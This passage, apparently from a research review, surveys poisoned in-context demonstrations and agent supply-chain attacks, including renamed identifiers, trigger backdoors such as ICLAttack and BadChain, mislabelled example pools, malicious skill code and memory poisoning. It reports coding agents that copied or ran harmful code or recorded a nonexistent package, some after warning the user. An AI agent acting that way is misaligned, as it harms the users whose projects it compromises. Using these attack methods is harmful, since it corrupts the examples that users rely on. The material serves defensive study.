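The study also tested two existing filters on the examples. ONION tries deleting each word and removes those whose absence makes the text more natural, as scored by a language model. STRIP mixes an input with other material many times and flags the input if the prediction hardly changes, since a backdoor trigger tends to keep the answer the same. On StarChat's defect detection with one altered example, ONION cut the ASR from 21.55 to 11.81 percent and STRIP cut it to 14.80 percent. With five altered examples, ONION cut it from 50.02 to 49.11 percent and STRIP cut it to 42.34 percent.

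Both filters were poorly suited to the attack. DICE adds no stray word and chooses names that suit the surrounding code. It also tailors the names to the query, so STRIP has no fixed trigger phrase to expose. The results use the same doubtful ASR as the classification table, cover one task on one model, and omit how often the filters damaged clean examples. A user can conclude that these two filters are not enough, but can't estimate what either would catch in practice.

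### Evidence from newer models

The open models in the study are three years old, and the commercial ones are no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave shutdown dates of 28 September 2026 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and 23 October 2026 for GPT-4-turbo. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either among the models awaiting shutdown. There appears to be no direct replication of DICE on a model from 2025 or 2026, but later studies test parts of the idea.

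Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also assumed a malicious provider in *BadCodePrompt*, but they put the unwanted code pattern in the examples themselves, where a careful reader could find it. They report an average attack success rate (ASR) of up to 98.53 percent on GPT-4.

The experiment by Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, is closer to DICE in method. They placed three solved Python problems in the prompt as examples, then renamed identifiers, such as variables and functions, until the model's answer to a new problem failed at least one test. Among problems the model had answered correctly before the renaming, the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of short problems was 82 and 41 percent for GPT-4.1, and 92 and 98 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack on Claude used only the model's outputs, so a supplier doesn't need embeddings to find harmful names.

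Each attack on these models took between 75 and 233 queries on average. Štorek and colleagues also tried to make the models write code that passed every functional test but failed a security test. This worked on 50 percent of GPT-4.1's answers and 40 percent of Claude's, at more than 4,000 queries each. In the cases they examined closely, the model had left out a safety check, which is harder to spot in review than a suspicious line.

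Trying names without guidance did nearly as well on the six open models as a search guided by the model's confidence, which added at most 8.79 points on the bug-finding tasks. Much of the success therefore comes from repeated tries against a model whose answers are unstable. Repeated tries help a supplier who sees the query and can test names before replying, but are little use to one who must choose the names in advance.

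In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has to choose in advance. They renamed identifiers in public Python files to imply that an unsafe practice was already the project's convention, then had coding agents complete the files. They used only files on which the agent had never produced the target weakness in ten clean attempts. With one mid-sized 2026 model, Qwen-3.5-27B, running in six agents, the weakness appeared in 22.5 to 56.0 percent of attempts.

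The ASR for clean files is zero because of how the researchers selected them, so the other renaming tests make a fairer comparison. Across the six agents, Chang and colleagues found an average ASR of 31.1 percent for targeted names, 11.8 percent for random names and 6.6 percent for neutral ones. Choosing names for their meaning made the attack more effective, but random renaming still succeeded more than a third as often. DICE's tables include no random or neutral renaming, so some of its effect may also come from changing the names at all.

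For the same four kinds of weakness, the XOXO method reached only 2.1 percent in the DICE study's tests. This is lower than the figures Štorek and colleagues obtained, probably in part because producing a chosen flaw is harder than producing any failure.

Attacks prepared on one model did not always work on another. For one kind of weakness, Chang and colleagues had models complete files prepared on a different model, and at least one attempt succeeded in 171 of 261 pairings. GPT-5.4-mini was among the more resistant of the ten models tested, with overall attack success rates of 5 to 12 percent, while rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 8.8 to 40 percent depending on the agent. None of the ten is a flagship model. The renamed code was also a file that the agent had to complete, and the agent may treat such a file differently from a labelled demonstration.

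Other evidence suggests that vulnerable examples have little effect. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, tested six models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw one C or C++ function, either vulnerable or patched, and had to write a different function in the same style. Seeing the vulnerable version raised the rate of flaws by only 1.0 to 5.5 percent, a difference that chance could explain. But a single bad example, picked at random and not tuned to the query, is much weaker than what the supplier in DICE sends.

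The same survey has the nearest test of DICE's main result on newer models. Renaming still misled the six models when they judged whether functions were vulnerable, although the researchers changed the function being judged. Averaged over several kinds of edit, accuracy shifted by about 4 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, relative to each model's own score. The researchers supplied no demonstrations because few-shot prompting is unstable on this task, so anyone who wants to use a supplier's examples for defect screening should first check that clean examples raise their model's score at all.

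## Judging which false examples mislead a model, and how far

The DICE attack changed variable names in code examples. An attacker can also reword an example written in ordinary text, change an example's answer or the reasoning that leads to it, or add a trigger. The part that is altered determines what a reviewer could notice and what access the attacker needs.

Most published attacks of this kind date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers tested them on models that few people still use. These attacks show which falsifications can work, but studies from 2026 are a better guide to current models. The newer studies mostly test false examples that nobody tuned against a particular model, so they may understate what a determined attacker could do.

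### Small edits to the input text

In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) edited the inputs of the demonstrations but not the labels or the user's query. Their software, advICL, ranks the words by importance, tries misspelling or replacing each one, and keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct answer. Each edited input must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. The attacker needs the query, its correct answer and the probability the model gives each label, but not the model's weights.

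On LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, eight edited demonstrations cut accuracy at sorting texts by topic from 77.8 to 1.8 percent, turning 97.72 percent of the correct answers wrong. With one demonstration, 59.39 percent became wrong. For judgements of film reviews, eight edited demonstrations overturned a smaller share of the correct answers, 56.42 percent. As with DICE, more demonstrations also gave the search more words to try.

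Wang and colleagues also built a version for an attacker who can't see the query in advance. It tunes one set of demonstrations against a small batch of queries, then reuses the set on new ones. It overturned up to 72.32 percent of correct answers on new topic queries.

ICLPoison, the attack that He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, designed, assumes less knowledge still. The attacker can rewrite part of a dataset from which the user later draws examples at random, but doesn't know the user's model, queries or prompt template. With no query to aim at, the method targets the model's internal state. It runs each example through an open model and records h_l, the list of numbers that layer l produces for the prompt's last token. For an original input x and an edited input x′, the score is

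min over all layers l of ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖

The search maximizes this score by changing at most five words or characters, or by adding at most five tokens. Because the score is the smallest change at any layer, a high score means the edit has disturbed every layer.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the study's five classification tasks. He and colleagues used Llama2-7B to prepare the examples sent to GPT-4.

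| Model | Clean | Random labels | Replaced words | Replaced characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72.3 | 57.9 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 74.4 |

On both models, edited texts that kept their labels did more harm than random labels did. The Llama2-7B figures are hard to interpret because they are far below the 37 percent or so that guessing would average on these tasks, and a model that was only confused should drift towards that level. Some of its outputs may not have been labels. The word replacement method also treats the nearest words in an embedding space as synonyms, but these can include opposites, so some labels may no longer have fitted their texts.

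The GPT-4 row is more useful to users of commercial models. GPT-4 lost 9 to 11 points when the attacker had to prepare the examples on a different model.

He and colleagues also tried poisoning only a tenth of the film-review examples, which lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 7 points. Each prompt held five randomly chosen examples, so about 41 percent of prompts would have contained at least one poisoned example.

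In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker far more access. Their attacker publishes the model and can read its gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the output. The attacker uses the gradients to choose a few tokens to append to each example's input, so that the model gives the same chosen answer to every query. When that answer was "positive", the share of negative film reviews that Llama 3.1-8B judged correctly fell from 81.0 percent to zero with eight altered examples. It fell from 91.6 to 8.2 percent with four, but only from 86.0 to 73.4 percent with two.

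This attack is easier to catch because it needs no trigger. A model that calls every review positive will fail the first test that includes a few negative ones.

### Triggers with correct labels

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, built a backdoor called ICLAttack without mislabelling any demonstrations. They added the same neutral sentence about having watched the film to some of the negative film reviews among the demonstrations, so the sentence appeared only beside the label "negative". When a positive review in the query contained that sentence, the model usually classified it as negative.

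The ASR here is the share of reviews from other classes that the model gives the target label when the trigger is present. It was 98.24 percent on OPT-66B and 86.58 percent on Falcon-180B, two large open models of the time. Under the attack, accuracy on queries without the trigger was slightly higher than with clean examples, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

The rate depended heavily on the trigger's position. On OPT-6.7B, it was 99.78 percent with the trigger sentence at the end of the examples and the query, 36.19 percent with it at the beginning, and 19.80 percent with it at random positions. An attacker who waits for users to type a certain name can't choose where in the query it will appear, and may succeed much less often than the main reported figures suggest.

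A second version changes the template, the fixed wording that frames each example and its label, and leaves the user's text untouched. It uses the changed template for some of the negative examples and for the query. The rate was 81.85 percent on OPT-66B and 80.76 percent on Falcon-180B. Only someone who assembles the whole prompt can make these changes.

### An extra step in the reasoning

Some demonstrations include the reasoning between a question and its answer. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *BadChain*, added a false step to that reasoning. A normal demonstration consists of a question q, steps x₁ to x_M and an answer a. The poisoned one is

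[q + t, x₁, …, x_M, x*, ã]

where t is the trigger, x* is the false step and ã is the wrong answer that follows from it. In the arithmetic tasks, x* multiplies the result by 2.1, so a worked problem whose answer should be 10 ends with 21. All the original steps are still there and still correct. When the trigger appears in a new question, the model tends to solve the problem properly and then apply the multiplication.

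Across six reasoning tasks, the average attack success rate was 76.6 percent on Llama2, 85.1 on GPT-3.5, 87.1 on PaLM2 and 97.0 on GPT-4. Two baseline attacks that worked on simpler classification tasks never exceeded 18.3 percent. Xiang and colleagues credit the difference to the added reasoning step, which links the trigger to the wrong answer. They also conclude that models that reason better are more susceptible, but they compared only four models, all from 2023. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that stronger recent models take mostly the output format from worked reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that the 97 percent would hold today.

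A reviewer who recalculates the answers will catch BadChain, because the poisoned answers are wrong. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about earlier attacks on reasoning. Its attack keeps the correct answers and alters only the reasoning, and it succeeds more than 70 percent of the time on the targeted tasks. But the attack works through fine-tuning data, so these success rates don't apply to examples in a prompt.

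### What a supplier can do that an outsider can't

Attacks like BadChain require control of the demonstrations while the model is in use, and a supplier of demonstrations has that control. Chaudhari and colleagues consider such attacks impractical in many settings because of this requirement, but Xiang and colleagues name third-party prompt-writing services as likely attackers.

A prompt-construction plugin can carry out ICLAttack and BadChain in full, including adding the trigger to any query. A hosted example store usually can't edit what the user typed, so its attack would have to use a trigger that users type on their own.

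Someone who submits examples to a public library sees neither the query nor the other examples in the prompt. ICLPoison and the reusable version of advICL come closest to this person's position. But ICLPoison assumes the attacker can rewrite existing data, whereas many contributors can only add to it.

A plugin maker has no more access to a model's internals than any other attacker. Anyone can download an open model and compute its gradients, but closed models don't expose theirs, so any attacker would have to rely on transfer from an open model, as DICE did with GPT-4-turbo. ICLPoison caused losses of 9 to 11 points on GPT-4, against 50 or more on Llama2-7B, which suggests how much less effective an attack is when it relies on transfer, though GPT-4 was also the stronger model.

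### Consistent false rules on current models

The 2026 studies examine how far a model will follow its examples when they contradict its own knowledge. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 test items in seven subjects, including physics, history and computer science. Each prompt states a false theory, gives worked examples that all fit it, and asks for the real-world answer.

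One item uses the false rule that the average net force on a moving object is F = M·V_f/t, where M is its mass, V_f its final velocity and t the time taken. The correct formula, F = M(V_f − V_i)/t, uses the change from the initial velocity V_i. For a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, the false rule gives 24 newtons and the correct formula gives 8. A model that answers 24 has learned the false rule and applied it to a case where it doesn't hold.

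The benchmark's main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of correct answers among those that are either correct or follow the false rule. The table gives the results for recent models, in percent.

| Model | Correct | False rule | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57 | 40.43 | 10.00 | 55.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31 | 49.71 | 9.97 | 44.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17 | 53.23 | 7.60 | 42.39 |
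| GLM-5.3 | 37.37 | 54.51 | 8.11 | 40.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40 | 56.54 | 10.06 | 37.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86 | 81.94 | 5.20 | 13.56 |

Larger models did not resist false examples better. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Scores on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.85 to 72.25 percent, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.58 to 24.12 percent. The drop is small, but these results give users no reason to rely on a larger model for better resistance to bad examples.

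The demonstrations misled the models more than the statement of the theory did. Removing the demonstrations from the prompts raised the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 models by an average of 29.83 points, whereas removing the statement of the theory raised it by 7.53. A supplier can therefore teach a model a false rule through examples without ever stating the rule.

Training can make a model more or less likely to follow false examples. Symbol Tuning, a method meant to make models learn better from examples, cut Qwen3-8B's Reality Rate, the share of answers that are correct, from 23.06 to 8.11 percent. Training that also included examples the model should disregard raised Qwen3-14B's Reality Rate from 24.12 to 36.87 percent, but the model still followed the false rule more often than not.

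These figures probably overstate the danger in one respect. In the example prompt, the writer introduces the theory as their own work and insists that it applies to real objects, so some models may have gone along with the user without being misled. But the benchmark is also easier than ordinary use, because it covers textbook facts that a capable model knows. With a new library or a company's own categories, the model has little knowledge to check a false example against.

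### When labels override meaning

In the ICLPoison results, random labels lowered Llama2-7B's score by only 6.5 points on film reviews, which have two labels, but by 29.5 points on a task with four emotions. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that random labels barely hurt in-context learning, which would make mislabelled examples a minor worry.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports that labels can override the input when every demonstration has the same label. Six base models were given eight demonstrations with one label, such as "cat", followed by a description of, for example, a dog. Accuracy was at most 12 percent on each model, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. Random labels do less harm because the right answer still appears among them.

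Varied labels alone didn't help. When Liu replaced the labels with five nonsense words, the four models he tested put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". He concludes that a model treats the labels in its examples as the complete list of allowed answers.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42 percent when "cat" was the answer in seven of the eight examples and zero when it was the answer in all eight. In another of Liu's tests, one correct example raised accuracy from zero to 100 percent when placed just before the query but had no effect when placed first. A supplier that chooses and orders the examples could produce either result.

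The models in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and most had no instruction training. Prompting Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in its own chat format reduced its gap between balanced and uniform labels to 18 points. Large commercial models may be less affected, so the percentages are best read as a warning about sets in which every example has the same answer.

### Plausible wrong labels

*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, November 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of mislabelled examples. Bodner studied models that take a text and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option, which companies use for jobs such as routing customer requests. For each query, his software retrieved the 20 most similar texts from a labelled pool and showed the model at most three per label. Most of the results concern a model called Jev, but he repeated the main tests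 on six other decision models.

Clean examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points. Bodner then gave 30 percent of the examples in the pool wrong labels. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when he drew these labels at random from all the other options. Labels he calls confusable, drawn from the three options closest to the true one, lowered it by 7.0 points.

After that loss, the examples added only 0.7 points compared with sending none, a difference that could be due to chance. The six other models lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them scored lower than they did with no examples. Smaller shares of confusable labels did less harm. At 10 percent, which was tested on two of the three datasets, Jev lost 1.8 points and still scored 8.1 points higher than with no examples.

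To find out why wrong labels hurt performance, Bodner used 1,057 queries, each with three correctly labelled examples. He deleted some or all of the examples, gave them different wrong labels, or gave them all the same wrong label. Deleting and relabelling both remove evidence for the right answer, but relabelling also adds evidence for a wrong one. On average, relabelling lowered performance by 13.1 points more than deleting did, and the gap reached 27.6 points when he changed all three examples.

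Giving the changed examples the same wrong label lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than giving them several different ones. This helps explain why confusable labels do the most harm. They come from a short list of neighbouring options, so the changed examples are more likely to share one, and the model may already give that label a fairly high probability. At 30 percent noise, accuracy also fell more in uncertain cases. It dropped by 15.5 points where Jev's first choice without examples had a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and by 5.3 points where the probability was higher.

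One correct example gave a good deal of protection. In a separate test on easy queries, relabelling one of three correct examples lowered the score by 2.9 points, relabelling two lowered it by 11.4, and relabelling all three lowered it by 38.2. Liu saw a similar jump when the last dissenting label disappeared. A supplier who picks all the examples can easily remove the last correct one. A contributor to a large pool can't delete other people's entries but may be able to crowd them out. Bodner reports that an attacker can do the same harm by planting near-copies of a query in the pool with wrong labels.

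Correcting the labels in a random tenth of the noisy pool recovered only 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost, as one would expect if every corrected label helped equally. Checking the tenth that the software retrieved most often recovered 1.0 point, but the difference is too small to establish that this method is better. A random check would be even less effective against a deliberate attack, because if someone plants three false examples, a random 10 percent audit misses all three about 73 percent of the time.

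Bodner advises dropping an example if a person doubts its label, because a missing example does less harm than a wrong one. Automatically dropping every pool item whose label differed from the model's own prediction didn't help.

Decision models are a specialised product, and chat models could behave differently. Bodner also ran the main tests on one chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, using a single dataset. These tests also showed the benefit of retrieved examples, the harm from a noisy pool and the extra penalty for a single rival.

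### Why correct labels don't make an example harmless

Checking every label would catch Bodner's wrong labels and BadChain's false answers, but it would pass every example in ICLAttack, where all the labels are correct. The problem there is that one sentence always appears with the same label, so a reviewer who reads the examples one at a time has no reason to object to any of them. DICE also gets past a label check, by using variable names that the attacker found by searching.

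Qiu and colleagues show that examples can do harm without an attacker searching for damaging ones. Replacing all 32 ordinary examples with their correctly labelled, negated film reviews cut accuracy on ordinary reviews from 96.4 to 56.9 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 98.2 to 66.0 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing examples with irrelevant facts about the world did much less damage, so a failure to identify the task doesn't fully explain the drop.

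The order of the examples also mattered here. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 28 of Llama-2-7B's 32 examples, accuracy was 72.9 percent with the replacements at random positions and 58.1 percent with all of them next to the query.

Newer and larger models were much less affected, and the largest models in the open Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 families showed almost no change on film reviews. On hard logic problems, adding distracting facts to all eight examples lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy only from 87.1 to 86.6 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 57.8 to 51.9 percent. Even clean examples slightly lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy, from 87.3 percent with no examples to 85.9 percent.

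A difference in tasks may explain why larger models were no better at resisting bad examples in FakeContext-Bench. Qiu and colleagues' examples were all consistent with the true rule, and a stronger model was better at finding it among the distractions. In FakeContext-Bench the examples agreed on a false rule, so a model that is good at finding rules will find the false one. If this reading is right, users of the strongest models have less to fear from odd but correct examples, but little protection against a supplier whose false examples agree with one another.

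### The falsifications compared

The effects below come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Altered part | What the attacker needs | What a reviewer would see | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or characters in the input (Wang and colleagues) | The model's label probabilities and, in the basic version, the query and its answer | Misspellings and odd word choices beside correct labels | 97.72% of correct topic answers overturned on LLaMA-7B |
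| Up to five words, characters or added tokens (He and colleagues) | Write access to part of the dataset and any open model | Slightly odd texts with their original labels | Loss of 9 to 11 points on GPT-4 |
| Tokens at the end of each input (Zhou and colleagues) | The target model's gradients | Stray words that don't fit the text | Correct judgements of negative reviews down from 81.0% to 0 on Llama 3.1-8B |
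| Trigger with correct labels (Zhao and colleagues) | Control of the examples and a trigger in the query or its template | A sentence or template that recurs with one label | 86.58% ASR on Falcon-180B with a sentence as trigger |
| Added reasoning step and wrong answer (Xiang and colleagues) | Control of the examples and a trigger in the query | An unexplained last step and an answer that fails a recalculation | 97.0% average ASR on GPT-4 |
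| Answers that all follow a false rule (Li and colleagues) | Control of all the examples; the benchmark also states the rule | Wrong answers that agree with one another | Six recent models followed the rule in 40 to 82% of answers |
| One label on every example (Liu) | Control of all the labels in the prompt | No variety in the answers | Accuracy of 12% or less on base models of up to 8 billion parameters |
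| Plausible wrong labels on 30% of a pool (Bodner) | Write access to the pool | Near-miss labels that take knowledge of the subject to spot | Loss of 7.0 points on Jev and 12.6 on average for six other models |
| Unusual but correct examples (Qiu and colleagues) | Control of which examples reach the prompt | Nothing wrong in any single example | Accuracy down from 98.2 to 66.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, with almost no change on the largest recent models |

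## Judging the added risk when an agent acts on supplied examples

Every effect in that comparison is a wrong answer. If a bad example leads a model to say that a defective snippet is sound, nothing happens until a person or program acts on the answer. An AI agent can act on it directly. If an agent is shown a code sample that loads a malicious package, it may copy that line into a project, install the package and report that the task is finished.

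*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from standalone models by the stages they go through. A standalone model answers a query in one pass. An agent reads the request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, picks an action, carries it out, observes the result and checks its work, often repeating the cycle several times. A supplied example usually enters at retrieval and can influence everything after it. Many agents also keep a memory, so an example from one session can resurface in another.

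To judge the added risk, a user needs to know how often agents copy a bad example, how often they run what they copied, and how long the copy lasts.

### A guide that names a missing package

Context Hub is an open-source service that gives coding agents documentation written by its community. Contributors submit guides through GitHub, and once a maintainer accepts a guide, agents can fetch it through an MCP server. In March 2026, the developer Mickey Shmueli tested what would happen if a maintainer accepted a bad guide, and reported the results in the LAP blog post *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli discloses that he makes LAP, a rival tool that takes no community contributions, so the findings favour his own product.

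He wrote two altered guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects bank accounts to an app, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each included a package name that did not exist on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The name appeared in the installation commands and throughout the code examples. The guides also included an instruction for the agent to list the package in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of project guidelines that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads before it starts work.

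A missing package is dangerous because anyone can register its name. An attacker who does so controls the package's code, which Python's installer can run during installation. Shmueli did not register either name, so his test ended with the files the agents wrote.

Shmueli ran three Anthropic models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, at four levels of reasoning effort. He did ten runs for each combination of model, effort level and guide, for a total of 240. Each run started from a clean project in an isolated container, with the guides read from the container's own disk. He uploaded nothing to Context Hub's live registry. Afterwards, a script searched the project files for the exact package name. The table gives the number of runs out of 40.

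| Model | Guide | Package in code | Package in guideline file | Warning to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku | Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet | Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet | Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus | Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus | Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

The prompts made copying more likely. Shmueli told the agents always to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation, so Haiku's perfect record partly reflects obedience to the prompt. An agent without those instructions might copy less, but the LAP blog reports no runs without them.

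In some runs, Sonnet warned the user that the package looked suspicious but still wrote it into the project. More reasoning effort helped Sonnet, which put the package in its code in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. It did not help Opus with the Stripe guide. Opus added the package to the guideline file in 5 of 20 runs at the lower levels and 10 of 20 at the higher ones, though these samples are small.

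Opus is the most interesting case for a reviewer because it never put the package in its code. In 15 Stripe runs it recorded the package as a project dependency, and someone who read only the code would have found nothing wrong. Programmers usually share the dependency file with their team, and other agents read it. Shmueli reset the project after every run, so no later session read an altered file. The experiment therefore didn't show the package spreading to later developers and sessions, though LAP blog calls this proven.

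The experiment also did not test whether maintainers would accept an altered guide. Shmueli notes that Context Hub's maintainers were merging documentation within hours while three proposed security fixes waited for review. That and the flaw in Context7 that let strangers' rules reach coding agents unfiltered suggest an altered guide had a fair chance of being accepted, but this is still a guess about what a maintainer would have done.

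The results also cannot separate the effect of examples from that of instructions. The guide contained a direct instruction to add the entry to the guideline file. The import lines appeared in the worked examples, but the guide's installation commands named the same package.

### Harmful code in a skill's examples

In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (April 2026), Qu, Deng and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the examples. They put harmful code into the code samples and configuration templates of agent skills, without directly telling agents to run it. They expected agents to treat the samples as the approved way of doing the job.

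Experts wrote 81 such skills by hand, and a model generated variations to bring the total to 1,070. Qu and colleagues then tested each skill on eight combinations of agent software and model, using a routine request to process a file. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the agent had refused, reproduced the harmful code without running it, or run it. Two security experts checked a tenth of the judgements and agreed closely with them.

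The four agent programs were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands. The table gives percentages of all 1,070 attempts.

| Agent | Model | Reproduced or ran | Ran | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
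| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5 | 27.1 | 10.1 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 61.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 4.2 | 6.5 |

Two pairs failed on more than 60 percent of attempts because of timeouts and incompatible software. The percentages count those failures as unsuccessful attacks, which makes both pairs look safer than they were. Among the attempts that finished, Codex reproduced or ran the harmful code in 29.7 percent, and OpenHands with MiniMax did so in 76.1 percent. Codex has the lowest rate in the table, but counting only finished attempts would give it the third highest. This recalculation assumes that errors were equally common whether or not the agent would have refused.

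The agent software had more effect on whether the model ran copied code than on whether it copied the code. Moving GLM-4.7 from Claude Code to OpenHands doubled the share of attempts in which it reproduced or ran the code, but the share of copied code that it ran rose from 14 percent to 81 percent.

In tests by Qu and colleagues, Sonnet ran harmful code 25 times in Claude Code and 115 times in OpenHands. Only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, so in most of the extra cases it must have written the code in Claude Code without running it. Qu and colleagues conclude from those five skills that the software hardly matters for a model with strong safety training, but the totals suggest that it affects how often harmful code runs. A report that a model is resistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which agent it was running in. The two programs differ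 in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether any one feature, such as a sandbox or a permission prompt, caused the difference.

The risk also depended on what the code did. Just over half of the test skills changed a project's configuration or the source of its software packages, and these accounted for 18 of the 25 cases in which Sonnet ran harmful code in Claude Code. Such changes look like ordinary setup work, and they can outlast the session because later installations use the altered settings.

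These rates contrast with the survey *SoK*, in which vulnerable examples had little effect, but the models there had to write a different function from the one they saw. A skill's example shows how to do the task the user has just requested, so copying it is the obvious thing to do.

In Claude Code with Sonnet, a plain written command to run harmful code never worked, while the examples worked 2.3 percent of the time. Qu and colleagues tried only one simple kind of command, and only with this agent and model, so the gap is weak evidence that examples work better. All the figures also apply only once the agent has loaded the malicious skill. They don't account for the chance that a user never installs it or that the agent picks another.

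### Examples that an agent saves for itself

Some agents collect their own demonstrations. When a task succeeds, the agent saves the request q and the steps it took, R. For a new request, it retrieves the most similar saved pairs and puts them in its prompt as examples to follow. An attacker who influences what the agent saves can therefore supply the examples, even though no outside supplier is involved.

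*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) summarises two earlier attacks of this kind. AgentPoison plants poisoned demonstrations in an agent's memory and searches for a trigger that, when included in a request, makes the agent retrieve them. MINJA needs no access to the memory, because the attacker sends ordinary-looking queries that lead the agent to save malicious records worded to resemble later requests.

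Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider both AgentPoison and MINJA impractical because an outsider rarely has access to somebody else's agent or its memory. This objection is weaker when the attacker is a supplier. A company that hosts an example store can write to it by design, and AgentPoison requires no other access to the memory. Similarly, when an agent shares one memory among many users, each user is in the position that MINJA assumes for the attacker.

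In MemoryGraft, Srivastava and He's own attack, the attacker only has to get the agent to read a document, such as a software project's README file. The document contains code that, when the agent runs it, builds a store of supposed past successes and saves it where later sessions will find it. The researchers tested this on MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their store held 100 sound records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks and marking them as passed.

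The agent searched the store once by shared words and once by embedding similarity, then merged the top three records from each search, so a poisoned record had two chances to be retrieved. Over 12 test requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were poisoned (47.9 percent), while poisoned records made up 9.1 percent of the store.

That result shows how well a few carefully worded records can compete for a place in the prompt. Srivastava and He write that the agent then adopts the unsafe patterns, but their figures count only retrievals, not the agent's actions. They also wrote all 110 records and all 12 requests themselves, so the share could be much smaller in a store with thousands of genuine records. An attacker whose code the agent will run can already do immediate damage. The memory makes the attack last longer, since the bad records stay in use until someone clears the store.

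Torres and colleagues measured how false memories affect an agent's later behaviour, using an attack called GhostWriter. The attacker emails a false statement to a personal assistant agent, such as that a colleague has a new address, and the agent saves it to memory. Across five agents and four models, the false information entered memory about 98 percent of the time and affected a later task about 60 percent of the time. GhostWriter plants facts and instructions more than worked examples, but both take the same route through memory.

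### A skill built from correct examples

Other agents condense their successes into a reusable skill, which lets an attacker do harm using only correct examples. Suppose an agent cleans several sales tables in which a blank means that nothing was sold, and correctly fills the blanks with zeros. If the skill it derives is simply to fill blanks with zeros, it will enter false readings in the next temperature table that has blanks.

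*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of overgeneralisation into an attack. The attacker chooses a habit and picks successful runs in which it was appropriate and made a real difference to the output. The attacker takes these runs from several categories of task, so that the habit appears to work everywhere, and adds a note to each one crediting the success to the habit. The agent's own software then writes the skill from these runs and tends to leave out the conditions under which the habit was right.

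The study used 15 runs, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two programs that turn experience into skills (AutoSkill and Trace2Skill). The tests covered judging whether one sentence follows from another (HANS), judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (PAWS) and writing data-analysis code in Python (DS1000). All figures are percentages.

| Program | Test | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
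|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | HANS | 94.00 | 24.00 | 73.68 |
| AutoSkill | PAWS | 80.00 | 57.62 | 17.86 |
| AutoSkill | DS1000 | 53.57 | 44.05 | 30.56 |
| Trace2Skill | HANS | 92.00 | 13.00 | 71.05 |
| Trace2Skill | PAWS | 78.57 | 3.81 | 95.71 |
| Trace2Skill | DS1000 | 53.57 | 35.95 | 36.64 |

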